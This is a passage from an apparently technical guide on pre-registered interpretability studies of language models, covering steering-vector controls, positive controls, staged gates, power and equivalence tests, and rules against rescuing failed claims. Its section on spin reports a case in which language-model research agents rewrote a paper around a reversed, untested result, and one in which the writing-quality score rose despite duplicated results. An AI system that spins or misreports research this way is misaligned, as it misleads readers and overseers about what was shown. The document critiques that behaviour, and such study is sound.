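Luo and colleagues had started with 100 directions per family, too few for any result to pass. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, so even if the vector had beaten every control direction, its adjusted p-value would have been 0.0297, above the 0.01 threshold. In general, each of *k* tests with this correction at level *α* needs more than *k*/*α* − 1 draws, which is 299 here. A team can do this calculation before it freezes the plan.

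The correction was not needed for the joint verdict, since every test had to pass anyway. Without it, 100 draws would have been just enough. But dropping it would not have changed the result, because 4 draws out of 320 give an uncorrected p-value of 0.0156.

### When the control resembles the tested direction

After the verdict, Luo and colleagues looked at why the sign-randomized directions had done so well. The four that matched or beat the vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Across the family, a direction's effect rose steadily with its cosine similarity to the vector (rank correlation 0.94). The team had not planned this analysis and did not use it to change the verdict.

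Coin flips can produce near-copies because the prompt pairs resemble one another. In this study, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so every pair probably shared that difference. In 100 coin flips, one side typically comes up about 10 more times than the other, so the shared difference remains at about a tenth of its full size. Averaging shrinks the pairs' individual differences by about as much, so the shared part can still make up much of the result. Rescaling then brings the whole direction back to full strength.

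Luo and colleagues predict the spread of the cosines with the ratio

*A* = √(mean of (*d*ᵢ·*u*)²) / √(mean of ‖*d*ᵢ‖²),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair *i* and *u* is the tested vector scaled to length one. *A* is close to 1 if all the pairs differ along the same line. It was 0.61 here, against a measured standard deviation of 0.58. Adding more pairs does not reduce it, because the shared and individual parts shrink at the same rate. In simulations for 21 combinations of data and layer, all from related Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Calculating *A* takes only the stored activations, so a team can check its control on discovery data.

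The p-value is still valid if each pair's sign would be arbitrary if there were no effect. But many of the directions in this control partly consist of the tested vector, so failing to beat them is weaker evidence against the vector than the verdict suggests. Beating random directions is also weaker evidence for the vector than it seems. Random directions averaged 26.5% of the vector's effect, and directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the tested vector reached 73%. Many different directions work nearly as well as the tested one, so the study gives no reason to think this exact vector is special.

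Retained alignment may also explain part of Eftekharizadeh's result. Erasing the component along a direction has the same effect if the direction is reversed, so a shuffled direction that is partly aligned with the real one, or with its opposite, would reproduce some of the real direction's effect.

Comparing averages can hide such alignment, because coin flips produce near-opposites as often as near-copies and their effects tend to cancel. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) examined 109 steering settings in four models and found an average gain of 0.124, compared with nearly zero for equal-length, shuffled-label and KL-matched controls. The controls therefore do not steer the models on average, but the best control directions could still match the tested ones. Raj also compared each setting with the upper end of its controls, but treats this comparison as descriptive because there were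 only 20 draws of each kind.

Luo and colleagues also used a control in the prompts instead of the directions. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who was wrong and one from a user who was right, then steered two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, the result that a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of them, it also lowered the score by more than the plan allowed when the user was right, so the vector may simply make the models contradict people. In human ratings of short written answers, however, DeepSeek-V2-Lite improved when the user was wrong and did not get noticeably worse when the user was right, while Qwen3-14B showed no clear improvement.

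### Whether the criterion can be passed

If no effect has ever passed a criterion, a failure may only mean that no effect can pass it. This was possible for SteerCheck's tail condition, which the vector had failed against every family. Luo and colleagues therefore ran positive controls afterwards, again fixing the criteria in advance. They built a vector that makes a model continue English text in French and, for comparison, a detoxification vector that they expected to be weaker.

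The French vector passed every condition, including the tail, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. Only the French vector was a true positive control. Its results show that a real effect can meet this kind of criterion, so the sycophancy vector's failure was not inevitable.

However, the later study used a slightly different criterion, with 512 items instead of 128, 999 draws instead of 320, and sign flips balanced within blocks of 16 pairs. It is also unclear how well a test that detects a switch to French would detect a moderate change in sycophancy. None of the three passes held up when Luo and colleagues allowed for a small violation of the assumption that each pair's sign is arbitrary. They set the sensitivity parameter Γ to 1.10, which in the usual form of this analysis lets the chance of one sign rise from 50% to about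 52%. The passes therefore depend on an assumption that is hard to check, although the calculation takes the worst case and so does not show that they are wrong.

Planting effects of several sizes is more informative than planting one obvious effect. Luo and colleagues constructed directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score, the direction that raises the score fastest. Using 100 draws per family and a looser pass rule, they detected a planted direction with a cosine of 0.20 against all three families, but not one with a cosine of 0.15. The undetected direction had a mean effect of 3.94, close to the real vector's 4.23, so the requirement to beat all three families could miss effects only slightly smaller than the one under test. A cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 would have been enough to beat the random family alone under the strict rule. These planted effects calibrate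 only the mean condition, so the effect size needed to pass the tail condition is unknown.

Some criteria have the opposite defect, because even an empty candidate can pass them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives a physics example in which a simplified description of a system may count as successful if it predicts its own future. A description that reduces every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. In language models, a standard score for the similarity of two networks stayed the same after a random rotation destroyed the proposed mapping between them. A test that required either a high score or a good linear fit accepted 12 of 20 null mappings. An intervention test, which checked whether a change in one model carried over to the other, rejected all 20.

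The same preprint shows that rejecting null candidates isn't enough either. It labelled each sparse autoencoder feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features failed this test, but they were easy to reject. The nulls that should have been hardest to reject, noisy copies of real features, scored at most 1.2, while the originals scored 137 to 187. The researchers then removed 405 accepted features one at a time. For 45% of them, removal harmed prediction of the labelled token more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had other labels.

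The features that failed may have had no specific effect, or they may have had one that the removal test missed. As a positive control, the researchers removed the gradient direction for each labelled token, which should nearly always harm prediction of that token.

| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign | Real features supported |
|---|---|---|---|
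| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

The rate of 0.07 was low because the control failed. In 93% of cases, removing the gradient direction harmed the labelled token less than it harmed other predictions. The test could still detect effects at that layer, where it supported 42% of the real features. The researchers therefore used the control only for the two Pythia-160M layers, where the test detected 90% of the planted effects and supported 40% of the real features.

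That 90% is probably too high. The researchers used the same score to validate the control and to count detections, so excluding layers with many wrong signs also raises the detection rate. Across all four layers, it would be about 61%. A plan can avoid this problem by validating the control with a separate measurement. Gradient directions should also have unusually strong effects on their tokens, so a test that detects 90% of them may detect a smaller share of real features. When the researchers switched features on instead of removing them, they found support for 65%, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. They had not specified this analysis in advance and it had no matched controls, but it suggests that the removal test missed some real effects.

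The invented team can prepare both kinds of control from its discovery data. It could name shuffled-label directions as the deciding control, draw 199 of them, and require that no more than nine match or exceed the real direction's rise in agreement, for a p-value of at most 0.05. Before freezing this rule, it should calculate *A* and check the cosines. If many of the shuffled directions are near-copies, the team needs more varied prompt pairs or a different deciding control.

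For the positive control, the team could use a direction that makes the model say "yes" to almost anything. At full strength, this would only confirm that steering works. The team should reduce the strength on the discovery prompts until agreement rises by only 12 or 13 points, about the smallest effect it can reliably detect with 400 prompts and a 10-point floor. It can then test the weakened direction against the full criterion, including the direction's own set of shuffled-label controls.

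## Staged gating and the meaning of a null result

Suppose the invented team adds its direction at layer 14 and agreement rises by only 3 points. The direction may have little or no effect. But the result could also occur because the model never represented the statements as false, because the autoencoder distorted the activations, because the test cannot detect an effect of this size, or because too few prompts passed the gates. A team that runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure can tell these explanations apart.

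### Five checks and their verdicts

| Check | Question | Verdict if the study stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Task competence | Can the unaltered model do the task? | Not testable |
| Instrument fidelity | Does the tool represent the model well enough? | Instrument failed |
| Positive control | Does the test detect a known effect? | Instrument failed |
| Adequate power | Is there enough data to detect an effect that matters? | Inconclusive |
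| Primary test | Does the result meet the criterion? | Not supported, or supported if it passes |

The order matters because each check is hard to interpret if an earlier one has failed. If a model can't do the task, a positive control on it will probably fail, but nobody will know whether the model or the instrument caused the failure. Panossian gives another reason in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*. A corrupted run produces numbers that look like a null result, and researchers who have already seen those numbers can call the fault fatal or cosmetic as it suits them.

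In the layer-14 study, the team first asks the unaltered model whether each of the 400 statements is true, without mentioning a user's opinion. The plan requires 90% of the answers to be correct. If the model recognises only 60% of the statements as false, much of its agreement with users comes from ignorance rather than sycophancy, and these prompts cannot test the claim. The team could write easier statements or choose another model.

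A claim can also be untestable because the data are unsuitable. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), which studies a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, judged one analysis "not evaluable" because the held-out data contained too little of what the planned statistic needed. A positive control had shown that the procedure could return a positive verdict, so the problem lay in the data.

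Next, the team checks the autoencoder against its cap of 0.05 nats. If hardly any prompts stay within the cap, the instrument has failed. An instrument can fail even when data collection goes smoothly. In its first campaign, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* obtained 1,814 of 1,816 planned responses from language models acting as raters. But the median rank correlation between repeated ratings was −0.63, far below the required 0.90, so repeating the ratings tended to reverse the order.

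The team then runs its positive control, the "yes" direction weakened to a rise of 12 or 13 points. The study detects an effect this small only about 80% of the time, so a single control would fail about one time in five even if everything worked. The team could instead run five controls on separate sets of prompts and require at least three to pass. A working test would meet this rule about 94% of the time, while a test that passes each control only by chance, 5% of the time, would meet it about 0.1% of the time. If fewer than three pass, the team again concludes that the instrument failed.

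Before the primary test, the team counts the prompts that are left. If the true effect is the 14-point rise seen on the discovery prompts, and 30% of answers change as before, about 125 eligible prompts give 80% power. With only 60, the power is about 53%, and the team should write more prompts or report the study as inconclusive. It should also plan for a smaller effect, because it chose layer 14 partly for its high score. For a true rise of 12.3 points, it needs all 400 prompts.

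A small study can still produce a valid pass, since low power does not raise the false positive rate. But with 60 prompts, the estimate has to reach about 13 points for its interval to exclude zero, so if the true effect is smaller than that, a pass would usually overstate it.

If all four checks succeed, the team runs the primary test once. A rise of 13 points that also beats the shuffled-label controls supports the claim, but a rise of 3 points does not.

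### What a null result does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much the earlier checks matter. Suppose that before the study the effect is as likely to exist as not. A working instrument detects it 90% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A broken instrument gives a positive result 5% of the time whether the effect exists or not. If *w* is the probability that the instrument works, the probability of a null result when the effect exists is

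P(null | effect) = 0.10*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*).

When the effect does not exist, the probability of a null result is 0.95 either way. At even prior odds, the probability that the effect exists despite the null is therefore

P(effect | null) = P(null | effect) / (P(null | effect) + 0.95).

With *w* = 0.5, P(null | effect) is 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525, and the probability of an effect after a null result is still 0.525/1.475, or 36%. If a passed gate raises *w* to 0.95, P(null | effect) falls to 0.1425, and the probability of an effect after a null result falls to 0.1425/1.0925, or 13%.

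| Probability that the instrument works | Effect exists, after a null | Effect exists, after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 13% | 94% |
| 1 | 10% | 95% |

Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.95 hardly changes the meaning of a positive result, but it makes a null result much more informative. This asymmetry holds only if broken instruments rarely give positive results. Some give them often, and then the gate matters just as much for a positive result.

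A gate has to be strict to have this effect. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.95 requires a working instrument to be 19 times as likely to pass as a broken one, for example 95% against 5%. If half of broken instruments pass, *w* rises only to about 0.66, and a null still leaves a 29% chance that the effect exists.

Gates also can't compensate for low power. With *w* at 0.95 but power of only 30%, a null result lowers the probability of the effect only from 50% to 43%. The probability after a null also depends on the prior. If the discovery data had already made the effect 80% likely, a null from the well-checked study with 90% power would lower that to about 38%.

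### Minimum detectable effects and equivalence tests

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. If agreement rises from 120 to 132 of 400 prompts, the 95% interval around the 3-point rise runs from about −2 to +8 points. If it rises by 2 prompts out of 60, the estimate is still about 3 points, but the interval runs from about −11 to +17. Neither result is significant, but only the larger study gives good evidence against a rise of 10 points.

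The minimum detectable effect makes this difference visible before the test. For an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold yields a significant estimate 80% of the time. A magnitude floor can raise this minimum detectable effect, as it does in the layer-14 study.

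Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating the detection limit in the same sentence as the null result, so that "no effect" becomes "no effect detectable above" a given size. Researchers should calculate this limit before the main run, from variation they have already measured. If no feasible sample size makes the limit small enough, they need a better instrument rather than more data. Saving the result for every prompt lets them repeat the calculation later without running the model again. They should not calculate power by treating the observed effect as the true one, because that only restates the p-value.

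To claim that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, a team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin *δ*, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tests two null hypotheses:

- the true effect is *δ* or more;
- the true effect is −*δ* or less.

If the team rejects both null hypotheses, it can conclude that the effect lies between −*δ* and *δ*. This is an intersection-union test, so each one-sided test can use the full 5% level. In practice, the team checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*δ* and *δ*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test puts 5% in one tail.

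For the 3-point rise on 400 prompts, the 90% interval runs from about −1.5 to +7.5. The team can conclude that the effect is smaller than 10 points, but it could not claim equivalence with a margin of 5. It would need about 1,030 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points when the true effect is zero. The plan has to state the margin, because a team that has seen the interval can always choose a margin just wide enough to contain it.

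Some null results are strong because the rival hypothesis predicts a very different number. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a model on bad advice in a narrow area can make it misbehave more widely. One explanation predicts that the model's loss is unusually flat along certain "persona" directions. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance (an exponent of 2), and a flat direction would give a higher exponent. Nadaf measured 2.001, while the same procedure returned 4.00 on a planted flat case. This is good evidence that the persona directions are not flat, though it comes from a single-author preprint on one model, and the planted case was extreme.

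### Three attempts to read the path not chosen

Sion tested whether a model that chooses between two paths also represents the path it rejects. Each prompt described a small symbolic world with two first moves, A and B, rules linking arbitrarily labeled states, and rewards at the ends of the paths. The model answered only "A" or "B", and a probe then had to pick the second state on the rejected path from six candidates. The worlds came in pairs, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds. Independent guessing would succeed in 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%.

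The original target was the last state on the rejected path. In all 300 pilot worlds, this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path. Sion replaced the target before measuring any activations. The competence gate, which required 70% accuracy on easy decisions, then stopped three models before the test. The smallest got 9 of 16 right (56%), and two larger ones scored 61% and 55%. Gemma-4-31B-it got 40 of 40 and later passed a separate check with new worlds.

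The stored activations passed their fidelity check because the output scores recomputed from them differed by at most 0.195, below the limit of 0.25. The plan required at least 180 usable pairs from 100 families of related worlds, and the sealed data contained 293 pairs from 200 families.

The criterion was conjunctive. The probe had to beat four baselines, each with a 95% interval above zero.

| Baseline | Its paired accuracy | Probe minus baseline (95% interval) | Passed |
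|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding of the prompt's tokens | 0.000 | +0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) | Yes |
| Probe trained on permuted targets | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) | No |
| Text features and the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) | No |
| Elimination using other decoded states | 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) | No |

The one pass means little, because that baseline never got a pair right and the probe did no better than guessing. The result justified concluding that this probe failed, but it did not show that the model lacked the information.

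The plan had a competence gate, a fidelity gate and a minimum sample size, but it did not require a positive control to pass. The probe compared the model's activations with a fixed, out-of-context embedding of each candidate label. Sion later returned to the development data and found that, with these embeddings, the probe could not reliably identify even states printed in the prompt. A required positive control would have ended the study with "instrument failed" and left the sealed data unused.

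Sion then replaced the fixed embeddings with activations recorded where the model reads each label. The new probe identified the first state on the chosen path with an accuracy of about 0.96, and its paired accuracy on the rejected path reached 0.688. But each world had only two states at the second step, one on each path, so a program that recognised the chosen state could name the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818, higher than the probe. More data would not have shown whether the probe's score came from elimination or from the discovery Sion was looking for, because both predict a high score. Sion had already written and frozen a plan for a new sealed test, but suspended it. The results supported a diagnosis of the instrument and the task, but no conclusion about the rejected path.

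The third design removed the shortcut. The rejected path now split into two chains of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two worlds in each pair swapped which chain led to which. The probe had to identify the chain that led to the reward. In the main condition, the prompt gave the swapped rules only after the model had read the candidate labels, so the label activations were bit-identical in both worlds. A decoder that used only these activations and the model's choice would give the same answer in both worlds, so it could not be right more than half the time.

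Sion first planned to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with 0.25. That figure comes from multiplying two chances of one half, which is correct only if the two answers are independent. If each answer has a 50% chance of being right, the general formula is

P(both right) = 0.25 + covariance,

where the covariance measures how strongly being right in one world goes with being right in the other. It can lie anywhere from −0.25 to +0.25, so a probe with no information can succeed on anything from none to half of the pairs. Suppose a probe always gives opposite answers in the two worlds but has no idea which way round they should go. The correct answers are also opposite, so it is either right twice or wrong twice, and it succeeds on 50% of pairs. In Sion's simulation of such a probe, the original rule declared a discovery every time.

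Accuracy on single worlds doesn't have this problem, because it averages 0.5 without information, however the answers depend on each other. Sion therefore compared single-world accuracy with 0.5, using a test that randomly reverses the sign of each family's average deviation. In simulations without an effect, the new rule gave false positives 2.5% of the time for independent answers and 2.2% for opposite ones, close to its 2.5% significance level. Sion recorded the amendment before collecting the activations for this design.

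The first run gave an accuracy of 0.479 (p = 0.75). Sion called this result inconclusive rather than null because the positive control, identifying the first chosen state among twelve candidates, reached an accuracy of only 0.399 against a required 0.80. This is an instrument failure in the table of verdicts above. Later checks suggested that the causes were a poorly chosen layer and too little training data. At a better layer, the control's accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.75 as the number of training worlds grew from about 218 to 852.

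Sion added 3,000 worlds and chose the layer by its score on the control rather than on the rejected path. On new families, the control scored 0.886 and the probe scored 0.756 on the continuation of the chosen path. The main figure, accuracy on the rejected path, could be interpreted only because both checks passed. It was 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18).

That result is exploratory, and Sion set no equivalence margin for it. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the minimum detectable effect was roughly 6 points above chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a signal as strong as the one for the chosen path, 26 points above chance, but it could have missed one of 2 points. The result therefore suggests that this probe finds at most a weak signal about the rejected path under these conditions. When the prompt gave the swapped rules earlier, accuracy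 rose to 0.703, but the label activations could then differ between the two worlds, so the higher accuracy does not isolate what the model represents just before it answers.

Sion decided against another sealed test because 600 new families would have given only about 35% power to detect a 2-point advantage. That implies 80% power would have taken about 1,900 families. A test that large was probably feasible, since the whole project had used about $4 of cloud time. Stopping was still better than running the smaller test, which would probably have produced an uninformative null result.

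### Verdicts between success and failure

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, which studies whether models work out intermediate values in arithmetic before they write an answer, distinguishes several kinds of non-pass. One test replaces the part of the activations that encodes such a value with the same part from another problem, and measures how often the answer changes accordingly. The value counts as used if this happens at least 10 percentage points more often than with a random replacement and the interval for the difference is above zero. It counts as not used only if the interval's upper limit is below 2 points, which is a one-sided equivalence test. Results that meet neither rule are "unclear", and a test is "unscorable" if its accuracy gate or positive control fails.

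One model solved 78% of its problems, but the plan required 80%, so its test could not be scored. Replacing the entire activation at the last token of some prompts changed nothing, so replacing only part of it could not have been informative.

A null result can give precise evidence about one hypothesis but none about a closely related one. In problems with a sub-answer, the researcher replaced all activations at the five positions between the sub-answer's equation and the token before the answer with those from another problem. When the two problems had the same final answer but different sub-answers, the output changed as predicted in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at an operand's token produced the predicted change in 88% to 90%, so the test clearly worked. The verdict was that these positions do not carry the sub-answer on its own. But these pairs can't show whether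 the model carries a finished answer, because both problems have the same one. In pairs whose final answers differed, the rate was 8%, and the verdict was "unclear".

A positive control also has to resemble the case under test. For one set of problems, the researcher removed the information copied from the question and about the final answer, which left 35% to 54% of the directions that encode the sub-answer. Replacing what was left changed 1% of answers at one position, which formally met the rule for "not used". In small test models, however, this form of the test was reliable only when at least 55% remained, and the preprint concludes that the result provides little evidence.

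*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026), a single-author preprint, is an example of stopping at the competence gate. Shan planned to test whether the activation difference between two operations, such as "next" and "previous", carries over from numbers to letters. In a screen of 720 prompts, the model's answers were exactly right only 61% of the time, and 11 of 36 combinations of task and wording passed. Shan did not go on to the planned intervention, so this stage gave no evidence for or against transfer.

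A redesigned stage, with new rules fixed in advance, included 36 candidate transfers and two separate datasets. Only one candidate passed in both. In the confirmation data, the model was accurate enough to test only 6 candidates, of which 3 passed. The other 30 were untestable, so the 35 candidates that did not pass in both datasets should not all be counted as failures of transfer. Shan gave the 30 untestable candidates a p-value of 1 in the multiple-testing correction, which safely avoids false positives but does not show that there was no effect.

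İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, treats a failed gate as a result. This single-author preprint is about code repair, not model internals, and tests whether small models fix more programs when given information about their errors. Its plan gives separate labels to studies that stop because too few tasks qualify, because a cheap preliminary check fails or because the design is underpowered, and none of these counts as an unfinished run. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), which follows a similar practice, all three first-stage gates failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. Reporting these outcomes can save other researchers from repeating them, but they are findings about the instrument or the task and should not count as evidence against the main hypothesis.

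One of İşcan's comparisons did reach its primary test. A model with extra weights trained on real error information solved 8 of 40 difficult programs, the same number as the unmodified model. With extra weights trained on mismatched error information, it solved 10. The tie with the unmodified model could also have arisen if the software had never loaded the extra weights, so İşcan checked that the output changed when they were on and returned to the original, byte for byte, when they were off.

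The plan required the real error information to win by at least four programs in each comparison and specified that a miss would mean "failed to confirm", never "refuted". İşcan states that the tie does not show equivalence, because the plan set no equivalence margin. But the preprint treats the four-program threshold as the minimum detectable effect, which is too optimistic because the study would miss a true advantage of exactly four programs about half the time, as with the 10-point floor at layer 14.

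## What may be claimed after the primary test fails

A study that passes its gates but misses its criterion gets the verdict "not supported", but the team still has nearly all of its results. The layer-14 team can look at 31 other layers, a good probe and eight topics, and some of what it finds may be true. The plan should therefore state what the team may write about such results and what it must do before claiming any of them.

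### Routes of rescue

Most rescues take one of five routes.

| Route | What the layer-14 team could write | Rule that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Another layer, metric, subgroup or threshold | "Steering works at layer 19" | Only the named layer, metric, prompts and threshold count towards the verdict |
| Promoting a secondary result | "A probe at layer 14 is 95% accurate" | The abstract reports the failed test, and no secondary result may support its claim |
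| Counting the conditions passed | "The direction met three of four criteria" | The criterion is conjunctive and has no score |
| Redefining the claim | "The direction is involved in sycophancy" | The plan contains the exact claim and the sentence to publish if it fails |
| Recasting a reversal as a discovery | "We find a direction that protects against sycophancy" | A result in the wrong direction is a failure, and any explanation of it needs a new test |

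Subgroup analyses are especially tempting because a difference between two subgroups can look like a finding. Suppose agreement rises by 8 points on the 200 prompts about health and falls by 2 points on the other 200, producing the overall rise of 3 points. Only the rise on health prompts is significant (p ≈ 0.04), so the team might write that the direction works for health but not for other topics. But the difference between the two groups is 10 points with a standard error of about 5.4 (p ≈ 0.07). The data don't establish that the topic matters, even before allowing for the many other ways to split 400 prompts.

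Panossian avoided this mistake in the study of theories and programs. One stage of the study changed a single input, and another changed two together. The only estimate that clearly moved came from the stage that changed two. Panossian had not registered a comparison between the stages, did not run one, and drew no conclusion about whether they differ.

Redefinition is harder to spot because the new claim often sounds like the old one. Saying that a direction "controls" agreement requires evidence that it changes the model's answers, but a good probe score is enough to say that it is "involved in" agreement. Readers can catch the change only if the plan contains the original wording of the claim.

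### Spin in clinical trials and automated research

Medical researchers call this kind of reporting spin. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials published in December 2006. It counted as spin any reporting, whatever its motive, that presented the treatment as beneficial despite the failed primary outcome or distracted readers from the failure. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in 18% of the titles. Common methods were to emphasise a secondary outcome or a subgroup, to report improvement within the treated group alone, and to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well.

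Nobody could do the same count for most interpretability papers, because it requires knowing which test was primary. But at least one case of the pattern has been documented. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that plan experiments, run them and draft papers. One project concerned absorption, in which a sparse autoencoder fails to keep a general concept, such as fruit, separate from specific ones, such as apple. The agents had predicted that features with more absorption would be harder to steer with. The first results showed the opposite, a correlation of +0.35 (p = 0.0003), and the agents rewrote the paper around the theme "Absorption as Steering Signature".

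Later checks weakened the new explanation. With matched controls, the effect had a p-value of 0.299. One further reversal had a p-value of 0.015 before correction for multiple tests, but the steering measure had reached its limit at layer 8. Later summaries of the steering experiments reported all effects as zero.

Wang and colleagues present this sequence as a success because the system downgraded its new theme in light of later evidence. That is reasonable, but the system had changed the paper's theme before testing the new hypothesis, and a team that stopped there would have published a falsified prediction as a discovery. In another of the system's projects, the score for writing quality reached 8 out of 10 while the supervising and critic agents gave the work 4.5 and 5, partly because it contained duplicate results. The system's builders chose and audited these cases, so the cases show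 what can happen but not how often.

### No-rescue clauses

A no-rescue clause in an analysis plan bars any other result from supporting the claim if the primary test fails. Panossian's plan had one, which banned any "partial or consolation finding". The plan also specified the wording Panossian could use for each claim. Panossian sealed the plan with independent timestamps before a public source of random numbers assigned the two formats.

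The clause mattered because an author without one could have built a paper around a single result. The reduced distance between programs, for changes to two inputs, was the only result among 20 tests to pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, and it held when Panossian removed the block with the largest effect. Panossian instead describes that stage as "a null with one endpoint inside it that moved" and prints the much smaller estimate from the rank analysis beside the result.

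A good clause limits what the team may claim but leaves them free to run and report other analyses, because those results could suggest better hypotheses to readers. The layer-14 team could write: "If the test at layer 14 fails, we will state in the abstract that the claim was not supported. We will not count any other layer, metric, group of prompts or secondary result as support for it. We will label further analyses as exploratory and test any new claim on new prompts."

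The clause also has to say when it applies. Otherwise, a team could escape it by deciding, after seeing the result, that the instrument had been broken. If the gates and positive controls come first, as in the staged design, the team has already given up that excuse by the time it reads the primary test. If the team later finds a genuine fault, it can withdraw the test as uninterpretable, but this leaves the claim untested, not supported.

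### Result tags

Readers often come across a result far from where the paper describes the plan, so Modgil tags each result in the three fluid-flow studies.

| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmatory (primary, secondary or descriptive) | Planned in advance and run once on sealed data |
| Exploratory | Found on exploration data, in stages chosen along the way |
| Post hoc | Chosen after seeing the results it concerns, even if computed on sealed data |

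The last tag prevents an author from describing a new analysis of sealed test data as a result "on the confirmatory set", which would be accurate but misleading.

The preprint's title, *Readable Is Not Steerable*, describes a finding tagged as exploratory. In that finding, a direction predicts a property of the flow without controlling it. This may well be correct, and the evidence is clear for the 21 networks examined, but none of the three registered tests checked it. Without the tag, readers would have to work this out from the methods section.

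### When "partially supported" is informative

Modgil's plans also allowed three verdicts instead of two. The first study tested whether a network trained to predict a flow organises its activations around physical quantities better than an untrained network does. One of its three criteria, on structure, required at least three of five quantities to be clearly easier to read from the trained network than from the untrained one, including the share of the area dominated by vortices. The hypothesis would be supported if all three criteria held, partially supported if the structure criterion held but another failed, and not supported if the structure criterion failed.

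Three of the five quantities improved enough, but the mandatory one did not, so the verdict was "not supported". Dropping the mandatory quantity would have changed this to "partially supported". Modgil calculated that, under this looser rule, a network trained on invented, non-physical dynamics and one trained only on single frames would also have passed the structure criterion. The mandatory quantity therefore prevented generic improvements from counting as learned physics.

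The third study tried to build "dials", directions that each change one property of the flow a network produces. The loudness dial was meant to change the flow's overall strength, and the shape dial how its energy is divided between large and small scales. Modgil trained five new networks and set the criterion for success as both dials working in at least four of them. Three would count as partial support, and two or fewer as failure. The loudness dial worked in all five networks but the shape dial in only three, so the result was partial support. For that outcome, the plan had already specified the claim that the design produces both dials "in most, but not reliably in all, training runs".

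That result could easily have been made to look better in two ways. One was to excuse a failed network that missed the limit on how realistic the steered flows had to be on only one of the two test sets, scoring −0.09 against a tolerance of −0.05. The other was to count a network as a success if either of two methods found the shape dial. The second method also worked in three networks, but not the same three, so at least one method worked in all five. Modgil reports this count as post hoc and gives it no weight because each network gets two attempts. This objection is sound, because if each method worked 60% of the time and independently of the other, at least one would work in 84% of networks, and in all five about 42% of the time.

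The table gives the chance of each verdict for designs that succeed in different shares of training runs. Readers can use it to judge how informative "partially supported" is here.

| True success rate | Supported (4 or 5) | Partially supported (3) | Not supported (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 13% | 84% |
| 50% | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 90% | 92% | 7% | 1% |

A design that works half the time would earn at least partial support in half of all studies. Modgil gives a 95% interval of 15% to 95% for the success rate and recommends at least ten new networks for the next test. The comparison with the three networks that lacked the key ingredient is also inconclusive. None of them had a shape dial, while three of the five networks with the ingredient did, but a split like this would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The verdict of partial support is reasonable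 in this study, but it mainly indicates that five networks were too few.

The second study's verdict of "partially supported" is more useful, because a reader can look up which of its two primary hypotheses passed, and that hypothesis makes sense without the other. Both concerned autoencoders that reconstruct the flow. The first, that a certain physical quantity becomes prominent in their activations, passed for both versions tested. The second, that an added training penalty would reduce this prominence by at least 0.20, failed because the reduction was 0.338 in one version but only 0.149 in the other.

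A planned middle verdict, such as partial support, can protect a false claim from failing if almost any outcome qualifies for it. If a plan grants partial support whenever at least one of five independent tests passes at the 5% level, a study in which every effect is absent will still get that verdict 23% of the time. The problem is worse if one of the conditions is nearly certain to hold, because the study will then almost never fail. The team can check for this before freezing the plan by calculating the probability of each verdict if the claim is false.

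The layer-14 team might reasonably allow one verdict between success and failure. If the direction raises agreement by more than the required minimum and by more than the shuffled-label directions do, but does not make the model say "no" more often when a user wrongly rejects a true statement, the team could report that the direction raises agreement, perhaps by making the model say "yes". If the direction does not outperform the shuffled-label directions, the team has no evidence that this particular direction matters and no basis for calling the hypothesis "partially supported".

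### Reversed results

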